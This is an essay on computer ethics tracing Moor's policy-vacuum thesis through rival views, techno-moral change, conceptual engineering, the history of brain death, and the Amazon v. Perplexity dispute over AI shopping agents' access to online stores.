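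To argue for this continuity, Johnson imagined creatures from space who look and talk much like us but sometimes behave strangely. We would have no reason to call their behaviour immoral unless it resembled something we already condemn, such as lying or killing. Similarly, people could not recognise a problem about computers as moral unless it connected with moral ideas they already had.

This is a good argument that people have to start from their existing moral ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas will stay the same. Moor's reply to an earlier version of her view, that the novelty of the species "sometimes infects the genus", concerns whether they later change. But his examples, privacy and copyright, are not core values, so the reply doesn't commit him to saying that technology creates new basic values.

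Johnson later came close to accepting his point. She wrote that policy makers in a sense "made computer software what it is" by deciding how the law would treat it. She also warned against always copying old arrangements, because that assumes they were ideal. Many early programmers had noticed that software, unlike a car, can be shared with everyone without its first owner losing it. She thought the argument over ownership was partly about whether to take advantage of that.

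### Maner's case for unique problems

Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, went further than Johnson and argued that computers create some entirely new moral problems. To count as unique, a problem had to involve computers essentially, depend on a property that only computers have, and be unable to arise without them, at least in its present form. To test for this, he looked for a satisfactory analogy, meaning a case that involves another kind of machine and lets people easily carry over their moral intuitions. If he found none, he took the problem to be unique.

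Maner's simplest example was a breakdown at a hospital in Washington, D.C. Its computer system counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the total in 16 bits, which could hold a number no larger than 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768. The system collapsed, and the staff had to work without it for a long time. Maner rejected an analogy with a car's mileage counter, which also returns to zero when it runs out of digits, because the car keeps going. The analogy would be satisfactory only if the engine, brakes and wheels stopped working too.

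But other machines do fail in this way. In 1986 a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed on a cold morning, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. As in the hospital, a small fault in one part destroyed the whole system. Most people would draw similar moral lessons from both cases. For example, engineers should look for such faults, and nobody's life should depend on a single unchecked part. Only a computer could have had the fault that caused the hospital's breakdown, but the moral problem is not unique to computers.

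Maner's example of copying is more persuasive. He denied that pirating software is morally the same as shoplifting, because a copy of a file can be identical to the original and the owner still has her file. He considered photocopies as an analogy but rejected them because they get worse with each generation. A baker's recipe seems a better analogy, since a rival who copies it word for word has a perfect copy and the baker still has the recipe. Maner's test excludes this analogy because it doesn't involve a machine, but it is unclear why a moral analogy should have to involve one.

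Maner also argued that computers create a duty to help disabled people use them. A paralysed man can operate a computer with a pointer attached to his head, whereas nobody can do much to adapt a bicycle for him. He thought the duty was so compelling because computers are so easy to adapt. This seems right, and it shows how a technology can create a new duty without creating a new value. People already thought it good for disabled people to be able to do things, and once a machine made it easy to help them in a new area, people had a duty to do so. Moor cited designing computers that disabled people can use as a practice that the core values clearly support.

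Maner concluded that a lack of analogies "forces us to discover new moral values" as well as new principles and policies. That would not follow even if there were no analogies, because people can often judge a strange case directly by asking whom it hurts. Maner also admitted that after twenty years, people in the field had not found enough distinctive issues to define a new subject.

Donald Gotterbarn, an American computer scientist, doubted that most of these cases had much to do with computing. In a 1991 remark that Mussgnug quotes, he wrote that if any story involving a computer belonged to computer ethics, then robbing someone with a scalpel would be a problem of medical ethics. He wanted to limit the subject to what computer professionals control, such as how carefully they test their programs. He later helped write two of the profession's codes of ethics, according to the editors of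 the textbook that reprints Moor's 1998 paper.

His scalpel is a useful warning against counting problems twice, but the limit he proposed is too narrow. Whether an insurer should infer illnesses from public posts is a question for more people than the programmers who make it possible. Floridi and Sanders (2002) similarly object in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics* that problems such as privacy affect nearly everyone in a computerised society, and that calling everyone a computer professional for that reason would make the idea of a professional ethics empty.

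### Information ethics

Floridi and Sanders divide the debate into five positions. The most pessimistic is that computer ethics has no foundation because its problems have no solutions. Donn Parker, who had collected people's votes on what was ethical in computing, took their disagreement as evidence for this. Floridi and Sanders reply that supporters of two cricket teams would also disagree about who will win, which does not show that neither team will. They also discuss Gotterbarn's professional approach, Maner's radical approach and Johnson's conservative one, and end with an "innovative" approach of their own.

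Floridi and Sanders argue against Maner that none of his examples is indisputably unique, and that a unique topic would not need a separate discipline anyway. Their main complaint about Johnson is that her metaphor does not settle how much the new species differ from their ancestors. Some might differ so much that existing moral theories could not deal with them. She also doesn't say which existing theory to use. Floridi and Sanders think that philosophers on her side have asked only what ethics can do for computing, never what computing might do for ethics.

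Their own answer, *information ethics*, would add a value to the list. Many moral theories focus on the person who acts or on the action. Environmental ethics and some medical ethics focus instead on whatever the action affects, and extend moral concern from human beings to other living things. Floridi and Sanders extend it to everything that exists, because anything that exists can be described as a body of information. In their view, everything has a minimal claim to respect, though other claims can override it. They call the sum of these things the infosphere. An act that damages the infosphere increases what they call entropy, and is to that extent evil, whatever its motives or its effect on anyone's happiness.

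Suppose a company deletes a former customer's file because she asked it to. On Moor's view, the deletion is simply good if it makes her more secure and harms nobody. On Floridi and Sanders's view, the company has also destroyed something with a claim of its own, and the deletion is justified only if her wishes outweigh that claim. Most people would probably not think the file has any such claim. Floridi and Sanders admit that their theory is not immediately useful for solving particular problems, but they accept this limitation in exchange for a general foundation. Even if they are right, it would be odd to say that computers created the value. If a file has a claim to respect because it exists, then so does a pebble, and pebbles would have had that claim long before computers existed.

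### When people's values change

Since about 2009 a group of philosophers, many of them Dutch, have studied what they call *techno-moral change*, in which technology and moral beliefs influence each other. Tsjalling Swierstra and two colleagues introduced the idea with an imaginary pill against obesity. Someone who assesses such a pill in advance will use current moral standards, but the pill may change them. If it worked, people might stop thinking of obesity as a failure of self-control, or start blaming anyone who refused the pill.

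John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) lists six ways technology can change morality. Technology can give people new options or make options easier or harder to choose. It can make new relationships possible, change the burdens people expect each other to bear, or shift the balance of power between them. It can also change how people see a situation, for example by giving them new information or new metaphors. The mobile phone changed the burden on people who are running late. In 1970, a man stuck in traffic could not tell his friends he would be late, and they did not blame him for his silence, but today they probably would.

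In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina draw on the philosopher John Dewey to describe values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge new situations. When a technology creates a situation that existing values don't fit, people may judge that situation afresh while keeping their general values, revise a general value, or develop a new one. Sustainability is a plausible example of a new value, since hardly anybody spoke of it as a value before industry began to deplete natural resources and pollute the environment on a large scale.

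Behaviour can change without a change in values. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys from the 1920s and the 1960s in which American women had recorded how they spent their time. Women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, despite new appliances, and the time they spent on laundry went up. The washing machine may have made people value cleanliness more, or people who cared as much about clean shirts as before may have washed them more often because each wash was easier. Vanek's figures don't show which explanation is right.

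A study of the plough deals with this problem better. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that ploughing had shaped beliefs about men and women. Controlling a plough takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men tended to work in the fields and women at home where people farmed with ploughs, while women did much of the field work where people used hoes. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested her suggestion in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They combined anthropologists' records of which ethnic groups had traditionally used ploughs with modern surveys, including one that asked whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. The descendants of plough users held less equal views about men and women, and fewer of the women worked outside the home.

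This might have happened because less equal societies were quicker to adopt the plough. To check this, the economists also looked at which crops the land suited. Ploughing helps much more with wheat and barley than with millet and sorghum, and ancient beliefs about women can't have affected the soil and climate. The results were similar. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who had grown up in the same country, with the same laws and kinds of jobs, people whose ancestors had used ploughs still held less equal views on average.

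This is fairly strong evidence that a technology can change people's values and not just their incentives, because few of the immigrants' children had any use for a plough. It isn't conclusive, because land that suits wheat may differ from land that suits millet in other ways that affected how families lived. But if the economists are right, the belief lasted for many generations after the circumstances that produced it had ended.

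Moor's list of values is consistent even with this finding. The descendants of plough users and hoe users all want resources and freedom but differ over who is entitled to them, as Moor expected of different cultures. He could add that the study is about what people believe is valuable, not what is valuable. Someone who thinks women have an equal right to a job will say that the plough helped to spread a mistake. That is a reasonable reply, but most people would ordinarily call a change in views about who deserves a job a change in values, and it is a bigger change than most changes in copyright law.

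### Concepts that already contain values

Another objection to Moor is that values and concepts are too closely connected for technology to disturb one without the other. Suppose a company secretly watches its staff through their screens but never uses what it sees. Whether it has harmed them depends on whether harm means only suffering or loss, or also includes being watched without one's knowledge. Investigating the company further cannot settle this, and anyone who decides it is partly deciding how much it matters to be left unobserved. Johnson made the same point about computing in general when she wrote that people who clear up conceptual muddles often make moral decisions "invisibly".

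Poverty measurement is a good example. Governments and aid organisations use it to decide where to send help, and researchers now train programs to estimate poverty cheaply from satellite images and mobile phone data. Mussgnug observes that specialists know that choosing a measure involves a judgment about what matters, and try to explain their choices. Developers of the new programs commonly take an existing measure and predict it, without justifying it or explaining what it leaves out. If people in one village earn some cash but have no clean water, and people in another have clean water but hardly any cash, aid allocated by income will go to the second village, while aid allocated by living conditions may go to the first. A developer who uses income because there is more data about it has made a moral choice, perhaps without realising it.

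People can sometimes separate the concept from the value by describing the act in words nobody disputes. They can agree that a supervisor read an employee's message without warning her, and then discuss whether he should have, without using the word "private". But this may not always be possible. The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty and treachery "thick" because they both describe an act and evaluate it. John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who didn't share the concern behind such a concept might be unable to work out how its users would apply it to new cases. If McDowell is right, a person who didn't care about privacy could memorise every invasion of privacy before 1990 and still not know whether others would think a thermal camera invades privacy. Technology regularly produces new cases, so people would regularly have to consult their values to apply their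 concepts.

Moor would have accepted some of this, since he expected people to revise their concepts while evaluating policies. But if the word "privacy" is partly evaluative, he cannot say that computers changed the concept of privacy and left everyone's values as they were.

The core values may have the same difficulty. A woman with a phone can drive to any address in Europe, but without it she can't find the next town. Her grandfather knew every road in one county and nothing beyond it. Both value ability, but it isn't obvious which of them has more. If her generation comes to count what she can do with a phone as her own ability, the word on Moor's list will stay the same, but people will value something different.

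### How abstractly to state a value

Whether technology creates new values depends on how abstractly the values are described. Moor wrote that people who eat different meals and live in different shelters are "remarkably alike" at a more abstract level, and the same is true of people before and after a new technology. The value of security has probably not changed since people lived in caves. Privacy from the government is a value that is a few centuries old and has changed with the telephone and the computer. Nobody in 1950 held the value of not having one's phone records searched without a warrant. People who say that technology leaves values alone are usually thinking of broad values like security, while those who say that it creates values are thinking of specific ones like the protection of phone records.

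Even so, the dispute is about more than words. One way to make progress is to imagine telling someone who held the old value all the relevant facts about the new technology, and to ask whether she would accept the new moral claim without changing her mind about what is important. If she would, the new claim only applies the old value; otherwise, it adds something to that value.

By this test, the duty to ring friends when one is late is not a new value. A considerate person in 1950 would have agreed to it at once if told that everybody would one day carry a telephone. The beliefs that Alesina and his colleagues studied give a different result. A farmer who used a hoe might have agreed, after trying a heavy plough, that men should do the ploughing. He would have had no reason to agree that men should also have first claim on office jobs centuries later. Sustainability is harder to classify.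 A mine owner in 1850 who knew everything we know about the climate might have worried about his grandchildren but not about people living five hundred years later.

A weakness of the test is that somebody has to describe the technology to the imaginary person, and the wording can affect her answer. If we tell her that the police will "search" her records, she may object more strongly than if we tell her that a company will "share" them. The test works best when we can state the facts in words that don't favour an answer.

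### Norms that already apply

Mussgnug has the opposite worry from the philosophers who study techno-moral change. He thinks ethicists have been too ready to treat each new technology, first computers, then the internet and now AI, as if it raised entirely new moral questions. He cites Moor's 1985 paper as an early example. In 2011, Helen Nissenbaum had similarly refused to treat the internet as "virgin territory" for privacy, where the parties must negotiate the terms of every transaction afresh.

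Companies now offer chatbots that give mental health advice. Mussgnug cites a Mozilla Foundation report on how widely such services share what their users tell them, including for advertising. Crisis Text Line, a non-profit helpline, drew criticism for sharing its users' data with a company it had set up to sell customer-service software. There was no real policy vacuum here, because therapists have long had rules about confidentiality and the people who wrote to these services were looking for much the same kind of help. The companies would already be answerable to those rules if they thought of their products as new elements within mental health care. Treating AI as a separate moral domain makes the rules seem to belong to another profession, and therefore optional.

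Mussgnug also blames the many lists of ethical principles for AI. A review he cites covered two hundred such documents, and the publication of new ones peaked around 2018. They mostly agreed on transparency, reliability, justice, privacy and accountability. People had asked for all five from banks and governments long before AI. This overlap is only weak evidence that AI has created no new value, since principles this abstract would hide most changes. But it does support Mussgnug's complaint that writing them took effort that could have gone into learning what doctors, journalists and statisticians already require of each other.

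He argues that a company should have to give a reason for departing from an established norm, instead of assuming that no norm applies. He does not claim that old norms are always good or that AI never needs new ones, and he sets aside AI systems with general, human-level intelligence, which might require more fundamental changes. Moor could easily accept that companies should have to justify such departures, because a policy vacuum requires that existing policies be missing or inadequate, and a company that has never looked at them has no basis for saying that they are.

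This advice is harder to follow when a system has no particular setting. A student who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with an essay may mention that she hasn't slept for a week and doesn't see the point of anything. A tutor, a friend and a therapist would each have fairly clear but different duties. A tutor might refer her to the college's counsellor, a friend might ring her parents, and a therapist would assess the danger and, unless it was serious, keep what she said in confidence. None of them would have to invent a new value, but somebody still has to decide which of them the chatbot should resemble.

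## How conceptual muddles are settled

When a sleepless student writes to a chatbot, the company that runs it can't wait for everyone to agree on whether the chatbot is more like a tutor, a friend or a therapist. Moor thought people should get from such a muddle to a policy by repeatedly taking a tentative view of what the new thing is, comparing policies that fit this view, and revising the view if the comparison shows it was too crude. He expected this to lead eventually to a policy that was justifiable, at least for a time.

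His six policies for a website show how far people can rank policies using shared core values. There are 720 ways to rank six policies, not counting ties. By those values, erasing the visitor's data and stealing it rank last, and giving the visitor a choice about cookies ranks above announcing a cookie, which ranks above setting one secretly.

These comparisons leave only eight of the 720 rankings. They don't settle whether theft is worse than destruction, and people may disagree about that. They also don't settle where the sixth policy, leaving no cookie at all, belongs among the three cookie policies. Moor ranked it below offering a choice, but he accepted that someone might prefer it if visitors were likely to misunderstand what they were agreeing to, which can be checked.

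In 2009 the European Union adopted something close to Moor's favourite policy, requiring websites to get consent for most cookies, and many visitors now click whichever button closes the notice. Moor's concept of a cookie also needed more work. He described it as information about the user's preferences, but an advertising company's cookie may hold only an identifying number, which lets the company recognise the same browser on thousands of sites. A visitor who agrees to "a cookie" without knowing this knows less than Moor's ranking assumed. People therefore have to go back and distinguish cookies that remember a preference from cookies that track a person, as the cycle recommends.

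But the cycle can lead people to different results. Suppose one firm starts by treating staff e-mail as company papers and lets supervisors read it. Its employees stop writing anything personal, so their e-mail becomes more like company papers and the policy seems right. Another firm starts by treating e-mail as private conversation and promises not to read it. Its employees write freely, so reading their messages would now be a serious intrusion. Each firm can repeat the cycle and find that its concept of e-mail and its policy still support each other.

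### Impartiality before consequences

In Moor's method for evaluating policies, which he called *just consequentialism*, people first exclude unjust policies and then choose among the rest by their consequences. They don't have to find the policy with the best possible outcome. Moor didn't want a very large benefit to excuse an injustice.

James Moor took his test of justice from the philosopher Bernard Gert. You first describe a proposed action as a general policy, keeping its morally relevant features. You then ask whether you could accept everyone knowing about the policy and being allowed to follow it, if you did not know whether you would gain or lose. If no rational and impartial person could accept it, the policy is unjust. John Rawls had proposed a similar test, but Gert lets impartial people weigh the same benefits and harms differently, so they may still disagree about some policies.

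In 1990 the software company Lotus planned to sell a database of 120 million Americans, with their addresses, incomes and buying habits. Marketers would have found it extremely useful. An ordinary consequentialist would weigh this benefit against the chance that people might lose jobs or insurance because of what the database contained. Moor argued that the database would be unjust even if it never led to such harms. Allowing it would mean allowing anyone who saw a large enough benefit to put other people at similar risk, and since people make mistakes, no impartial person would agree to that. Lotus might still choose among policies that an impartial person could accept, such as selling details only of people who had consented, or averages for whole neighbourhoods. The company gave up the plan after a public outcry.

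This test works well when people agree on how to describe the policy, but in a muddle they often don't. A supervisor who opens an employee's e-mail could be following the policy "Anyone may inspect documents stored on his own machines," which sounds like something an impartial person could accept, or "Anyone may listen to private conversations on a line he owns," which doesn't. Moor can answer that the description should include every relevant feature, such as who owns the machine, what the message is about and what the employee had been told. This helps, but people who disagree about whether e-mail is like a letter or a telephone call usually disagree about which of these features matter most.

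The same difficulty affects Moor's argument about copying software. Suppose a woman illegally copies her word processor for a graduate student who could never have afforded it. Moor described this as breaking the law to benefit a friend, and argued that no impartial person would risk letting everyone break laws for that reason. But she could describe her policy more narrowly, as copying a program only for people who would not have bought it. People would sometimes apply this policy dishonestly, but it carries much less risk than a general permission to break laws for friends. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1995 that such copying is sometimes permissible. *Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) agrees with Gert that it is immoral, and extends his argument to other common excuses for copying.

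Impartiality also doesn't guarantee that people consider the right things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide who gets an heirloom, after promising it to Phil. The toss is impartial, but it ignores the promise. Similarly, a firm that weighed everyone's interests fairly when deciding whether to read its staff's e-mail would still act wrongly if it forgot it had promised not to.

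### Rival analogies

People can also settle a muddle by comparing the new case with a familiar one. A good analogy identifies the reason for the verdict in the familiar case and shows that the same reason applies to the new one. Moor's example was a programmer who wonders whether to tell a client that a program is unstable. She would not approve if her stockbroker failed to tell her that a stock was volatile, so she should tell the client. Although programs and stocks are otherwise very different, the comparison is convincing because in both cases a customer relies on an expert for information about a risk that is hard for the customer to get alone.

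A muddle often arises because more than one analogy fits. Moor asked whether the internet is more like a magazine, which people read when they choose to, or more like television. The difference mattered in American law, which let the government control what broadcasters said more tightly than what newspapers printed. In 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The government defended the law partly by citing precedents about broadcasting. Those precedents rested on reasons such as the shortage of frequencies and the chance that a child would come across a programme by accident. The Court found that these reasons hardly applied to the internet, where anyone could publish and people seldom encountered such material without looking for it, and it struck down the relevant parts of the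 law.

This was a sensible way to choose between the analogies, but the result depended on what the internet was like in 1997. Many people now watch videos that a company's program selects and starts for them, which is more like television. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and said that smartphones and streaming had made such material much easier for adolescents to reach.

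Floridi and Sanders complain that computer ethics has relied too much on analogies between individual cases, and that the results have been "inconsistencies, inadequacies and an unsatisfying lack of general principles". For example, a firm might compare e-mail to letters on company stationery, and later compare voicemail to telephone calls. Its supervisors could then read what an employee typed to her doctor but not listen to the same message if she left it as a voicemail. Each decision seems reasonable on its own, so nobody notices the conflict until someone compares them.

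Floridi and Sanders also think that people who work only from cases will slowly rediscover distinctions that moral philosophers made long ago. That is probably true, but a general principle is not always easier to apply. A firm that adopts the principle "protect private communication" still has to decide whether e-mail is private, and will probably decide by comparing it with something else. The best remedy for inconsistent analogies may be to state the reason for each one, so that people can check whether it holds in the next case.

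### Changing the concept

Sometimes no familiar concept gives acceptable results, and people have to consider changing one. Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts *conceptual engineering*. People can keep a concept as it is, stretch it to cover the new case, split it into several, or replace it. Judges applied the existing concept of theft to stolen computers. Congress stretched "copy" to include computer chips. Blackburn's example splits the concept of mother into three. Hopster et al. mention the philosopher Sally Haslanger's proposal to replace "mother" and "father" with "parent", to promote equality between the sexes.

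People can use imaginary cases to look for unintended consequences of a new definition before they adopt it. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a widely used definition of a "stakeholder" as anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. Designers are supposed to consult stakeholders. But this definition would include a private prison owner who profits from a system that keeps people in jail, and few designers would think they owed him a say. They can then either change the definition or give up the rule that every stakeholder should have a say.

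A more basic objection is that changing a concept only changes the subject. Peter Strawson raised it against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted philosophers to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Hopster et al. answer with the example of Pluto. When astronomers realised that there might be hundreds of objects like Pluto beyond Neptune, they could have accepted them all as planets, but in 2006 they adopted a definition that excluded Pluto and the others. This changed what the word "planet" was about, and Hopster et al. think science was better for it. That is a fair answer for astronomy, but it is less reassuring when a concept matters to people for reasons unrelated to science.

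### Brain death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors could treat the loss of breathing, heartbeat and brain function as a single event, because when one stopped for good the others soon followed. Ventilators then made it possible to keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had been destroyed. Because the heart can beat without the brain, his would continue as long as it had oxygen. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients. They called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, but did not claim that the patients were dead.

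In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed that doctors should declare patients on ventilators dead if they did not respond even to pain, made no movements, showed no reflexes, and did not breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors were to repeat the tests a day later and exclude patients who were very cold or had taken sedatives.

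Beecher's committee gave two reasons for the change. Keeping these patients on ventilators burdened their families and the hospitals that needed the beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. The second reason had become urgent because Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town eight months earlier, and a heart soon becomes useless for transplant after it stops. Two of the committee's thirteen members, Joseph Murray and John Merrill, had pioneered kidney transplantation. The historian David Rothman later found that the dean of the medical school had objected to a draft because it suggested that the committee wanted to redefine death to obtain more organs.

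Historians disagree about how much the need for organs motivated the committee. Beecher had also worried for years about pointless treatment, and these patients had puzzled doctors before anyone transplanted a heart. The committee's conclusion could be true even if the need for organs influenced it. But that need is a reason to check the argument carefully, especially since the committee spent most of its report on how to diagnose the condition and said little about why it should count as death.

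The committee's two reasons are also not equally strong today. Since the 1970s American courts have let families and doctors switch off ventilators even when the patient is legally alive, so nobody needs the concept of brain death to end pointless treatment. Transplant surgeons still need it, because they follow a rule against taking vital organs from the living.

Most American states adopted a law based on a 1981 model statute that counts a person as dead if either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped. The usual justification for the brain criterion was that the brain holds the body together as a single organism. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases that seemed to contradict this. Some bodies had survived for months after a diagnosis of brain death, and one for more than fourteen years. Such bodies can digest food, heal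 wounds and fight infections, and pregnant women in this condition have carried babies until doctors could deliver them. In 2008 an American presidential council conceded that the old justification was unconvincing, but defended the criterion by arguing instead that a living organism must have some drive to act on its surroundings, such as the drive to breathe.

A council that changes its explanation but keeps its conclusion invites suspicion, although people sometimes hold a correct belief for a poor reason. Some critics, including the doctor Robert Truog and the philosopher Franklin Miller, think these patients are alive, but that surgeons may still take their organs if the patients agreed in advance. This would keep the traditional concept of death and change the rule about organs. Others think that a person dies when she permanently loses consciousness. By that definition, many patients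 who breathe without a machine would also be dead, but few people are willing to bury a patient who is still breathing.

Disagreement over the brain criterion can leave a person legally dead in one state and alive in another. In December 2013 doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications of throat surgery. Her family did not accept this and moved her to New Jersey, where the law exempts people with religious objections to the criterion. She remained on a ventilator there until 2018 and has two death certificates, more than four years apart. American legal experts began to revise the model statute defining death in 2021 but stopped in 2023 because they could not agree.

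Strawson's objection is stronger here than it is for Pluto. A woman who asks whether her husband is dead wants to know whether he is gone, not whether he meets a definition that hospitals find convenient. One could reply that the old concept of death doesn't settle her question, because the people who used it had never seen a body with a beating heart and no brain function. In that case somebody has to extend the concept, but they should consider her purposes as well as the surgeons'.

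### Before the harm or after it

The Harvard committee met more than a decade after doctors had begun to see such patients. People might do better to settle a muddle before it arises. Brey (2012) proposes an "anticipatory technology ethics", which would examine a technology before it is fully established. Brey argues that people then have time to prepare for moral dilemmas, and developers can still change the technology or its intended uses. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change but hard to understand, and that by the time people understand it, it has become expensive to change. By the time European law required consent for cookies, for example, a large advertising industry depended on them.

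David Horner, who writes on computer ethics, doubts that people can fill policy vacuums by anticipating them. His main example is nanotechnology, which different writers have called revolutionary, a modest improvement or impossible. Forecasters have too little information, and a forecast can itself change what happens. Horner thinks making a forecast without enough evidence is improper, not just mistaken. He also doubts that people can forecast their own moral views. Applying a moral concept to a radically new situation may be "a matter of decision rather than definition", and he thinks people can't make such decisions before the situation arises.

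Horner is right that early decisions may overlook what turns out to matter. A committee in 1930 could have imagined a machine that kept a body breathing after its brain was destroyed, but probably not that surgeons would want the heart. Still, it is too strong to say that people can't decide anything in advance. They write wills, and many leave instructions about their medical treatment, although they may change their minds when they fall ill.

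Anticipation also doesn't require predicting what will happen. Without knowing how many people would misuse the Lotus database, anyone could see that the company would be unable to get copies back once it had sold them on CDs, which was a good reason to decide early. If a company can easily reverse what it does, as when it changes the order of search results, it may be better to adopt a provisional policy and revise it when people complain. Moor compared making policy to sailing, in which the sailor must avoid the reefs but can choose among many other courses and adjust as the wind changes. This is sensible advice if somebody can tell which policies must be avoided.

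### Who may decide

Hopster et al. ask whether the definition of a planet was a matter for astronomers alone. Who decided probably didn't matter much, because anyone can still call Pluto a planet without harming anybody. But a hospital, an insurer and a widow can't each use their own definition of death if they have to deal with one another.

The Harvard committee consisted mostly of doctors from one university. They could judge whether a patient's brain would recover, but that did not qualify them to decide whether a person whose brain would never recover was dead. In 1957 Pope Pius XII had told a meeting of anaesthetists that doctors should define the moment of death, but not everyone was as willing to leave the question to them. The committee had no power to change the law, and American legislatures began to do so only in 1970, starting with Kansas.

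Legislatures have a better claim to decide such questions, since voters can remove their members, but they don't have to give everyone the same answer. Japan's first law on brain death, passed in 1997, let people decide for themselves to some extent. Doctors could declare a patient dead by the brain criterion only if he had agreed in writing to donate his organs and his family did not object. Of two patients in the same condition, one could be legally dead and the other alive. This seems odd if death is a fact about the body, but nobody had to accept a disputed definition so that somebody else could have a transplant. Very few people became donors, and a reform that took effect in 2010 dropped the requirement of written consent.

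In computing, the people who build a product often settle the muddle. A company that makes a web browser decides whether the browser accepts tracking cookies by default, and most users never change the setting. The company may choose well, but unlike a court it doesn't have to publish its reasons or hear from the people affected. A company deciding whether its chatbot should act as a tutor or a therapist has the same freedom, though whether it may leave that decision to the chatbot is a separate question.

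## Does an AI agent with correct rules still need judgment?

No company can write an instruction for every situation its AI system will meet, so developers rely partly on high-level rules such as "respect privacy," which don't list the cases they cover. The cases these rules leave unclear matter more when the system is an AI agent, which buys things or sends messages on someone's behalf with limited supervision, because it may act before anyone checks its decision.

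Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle through her account at an online store. The agent's developer has told it to respect property and to avoid unauthorized access to computers. Both are good rules, and the agent follows them whenever it can tell what they require. But the store's owner bars automated agents. If the agent counts as a tool the woman is using, then she is using her own account. If it counts as a stranger she has sent, the owner may turn it away, just as a shopkeeper may refuse to serve a man he has banned, even if the man brings a customer's shopping list and money.

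The argument that such an agent needs judgment has five steps:

1. High-level rules use general concepts, such as property and access.
2. New technology produces cases that these concepts do not settle.
3. An agent will meet some of these cases before any court or other authority has decided them.
4. A further rule about how to apply the first one would itself need applying.
5. So the agent must sometimes use judgment, which means deciding how a rule applies when neither its wording nor another rule settles the matter.

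Moor made a similar point in 1985, though about people who make policies rather than machines that follow them. He wrote that people usually can't get a policy by mechanically applying an ethical theory, because the new situation is conceptually unclear.

Rules clearly use concepts. A developer could train the agent on examples of good and bad behaviour instead of giving it a written rule, but this leaves the same gap, since many different definitions can fit all the examples. The argument holds even if some concepts lack open texture, because it needs only a few important ones to fail in new cases, and "access" seems to be one. Until recently, the same person nearly always held the account, looked at the pages and pressed the buttons, so nobody had to decide which of these roles the store had given access to.

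### Amazon v. Perplexity

A real case of this kind has been in the American courts since November 2025. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can log in to a customer's account and shop for him. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for the next step. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that his company's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Comet used it anyway, without sending the label that would have identified the assistant as an agent. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that this interfered with its efforts to manage security risks, and that Perplexity's terms gave the start-up broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details.

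Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s federal anti-hacking law that punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a district judge provisionally sided with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorized the access and that it made no difference whether its customers had. Her order never took effect, because the appeals court put it on hold and threw it out in August.

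In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, as Judge Smith (2026) explained, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser displays pages passively, while the assistant acts on its own, and that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". The three appeals court judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and that the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity might have been liable for using that tool to enter Amazon's computers, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's directly.

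So the agent was legally neither the user nor a stranger. Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It concerned the word "access" in the federal statute and a similar Californian one, on the facts then before the court, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in some other way. Amazon could also still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

Amazon soon relied on those terms against Meta. In September, after the appeals court had refused to rehear the case, Amazon began to block Meta's new assistant, Muse, and showed shoppers a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating its Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. She also reports Amazon's view that an agent should respect a store's decision not to take part, as a food delivery app should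 respect a restaurant's.

This comparison is somewhat persuasive, but others fit too. A delivery app offers a restaurant's meals to the public under its own name, so the restaurant reasonably wants a say. A housekeeper who buys groceries on her employer's account doesn't seem to need the shop's permission. Muse is like the app in that one company runs it for many customers, but on each trip it acts for one customer who already has an account, as the housekeeper does.

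Comet runs on the customer's own computer, but Muse runs on a cloud computer that Meta supplies, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out. A court might therefore find that Meta is the one entering the store, a finding that Smith had expressly left room for. Amazon has amended its suit against Perplexity to accuse the company of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December 2026, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). No court has finally decided whether Comet's shopping was lawful.

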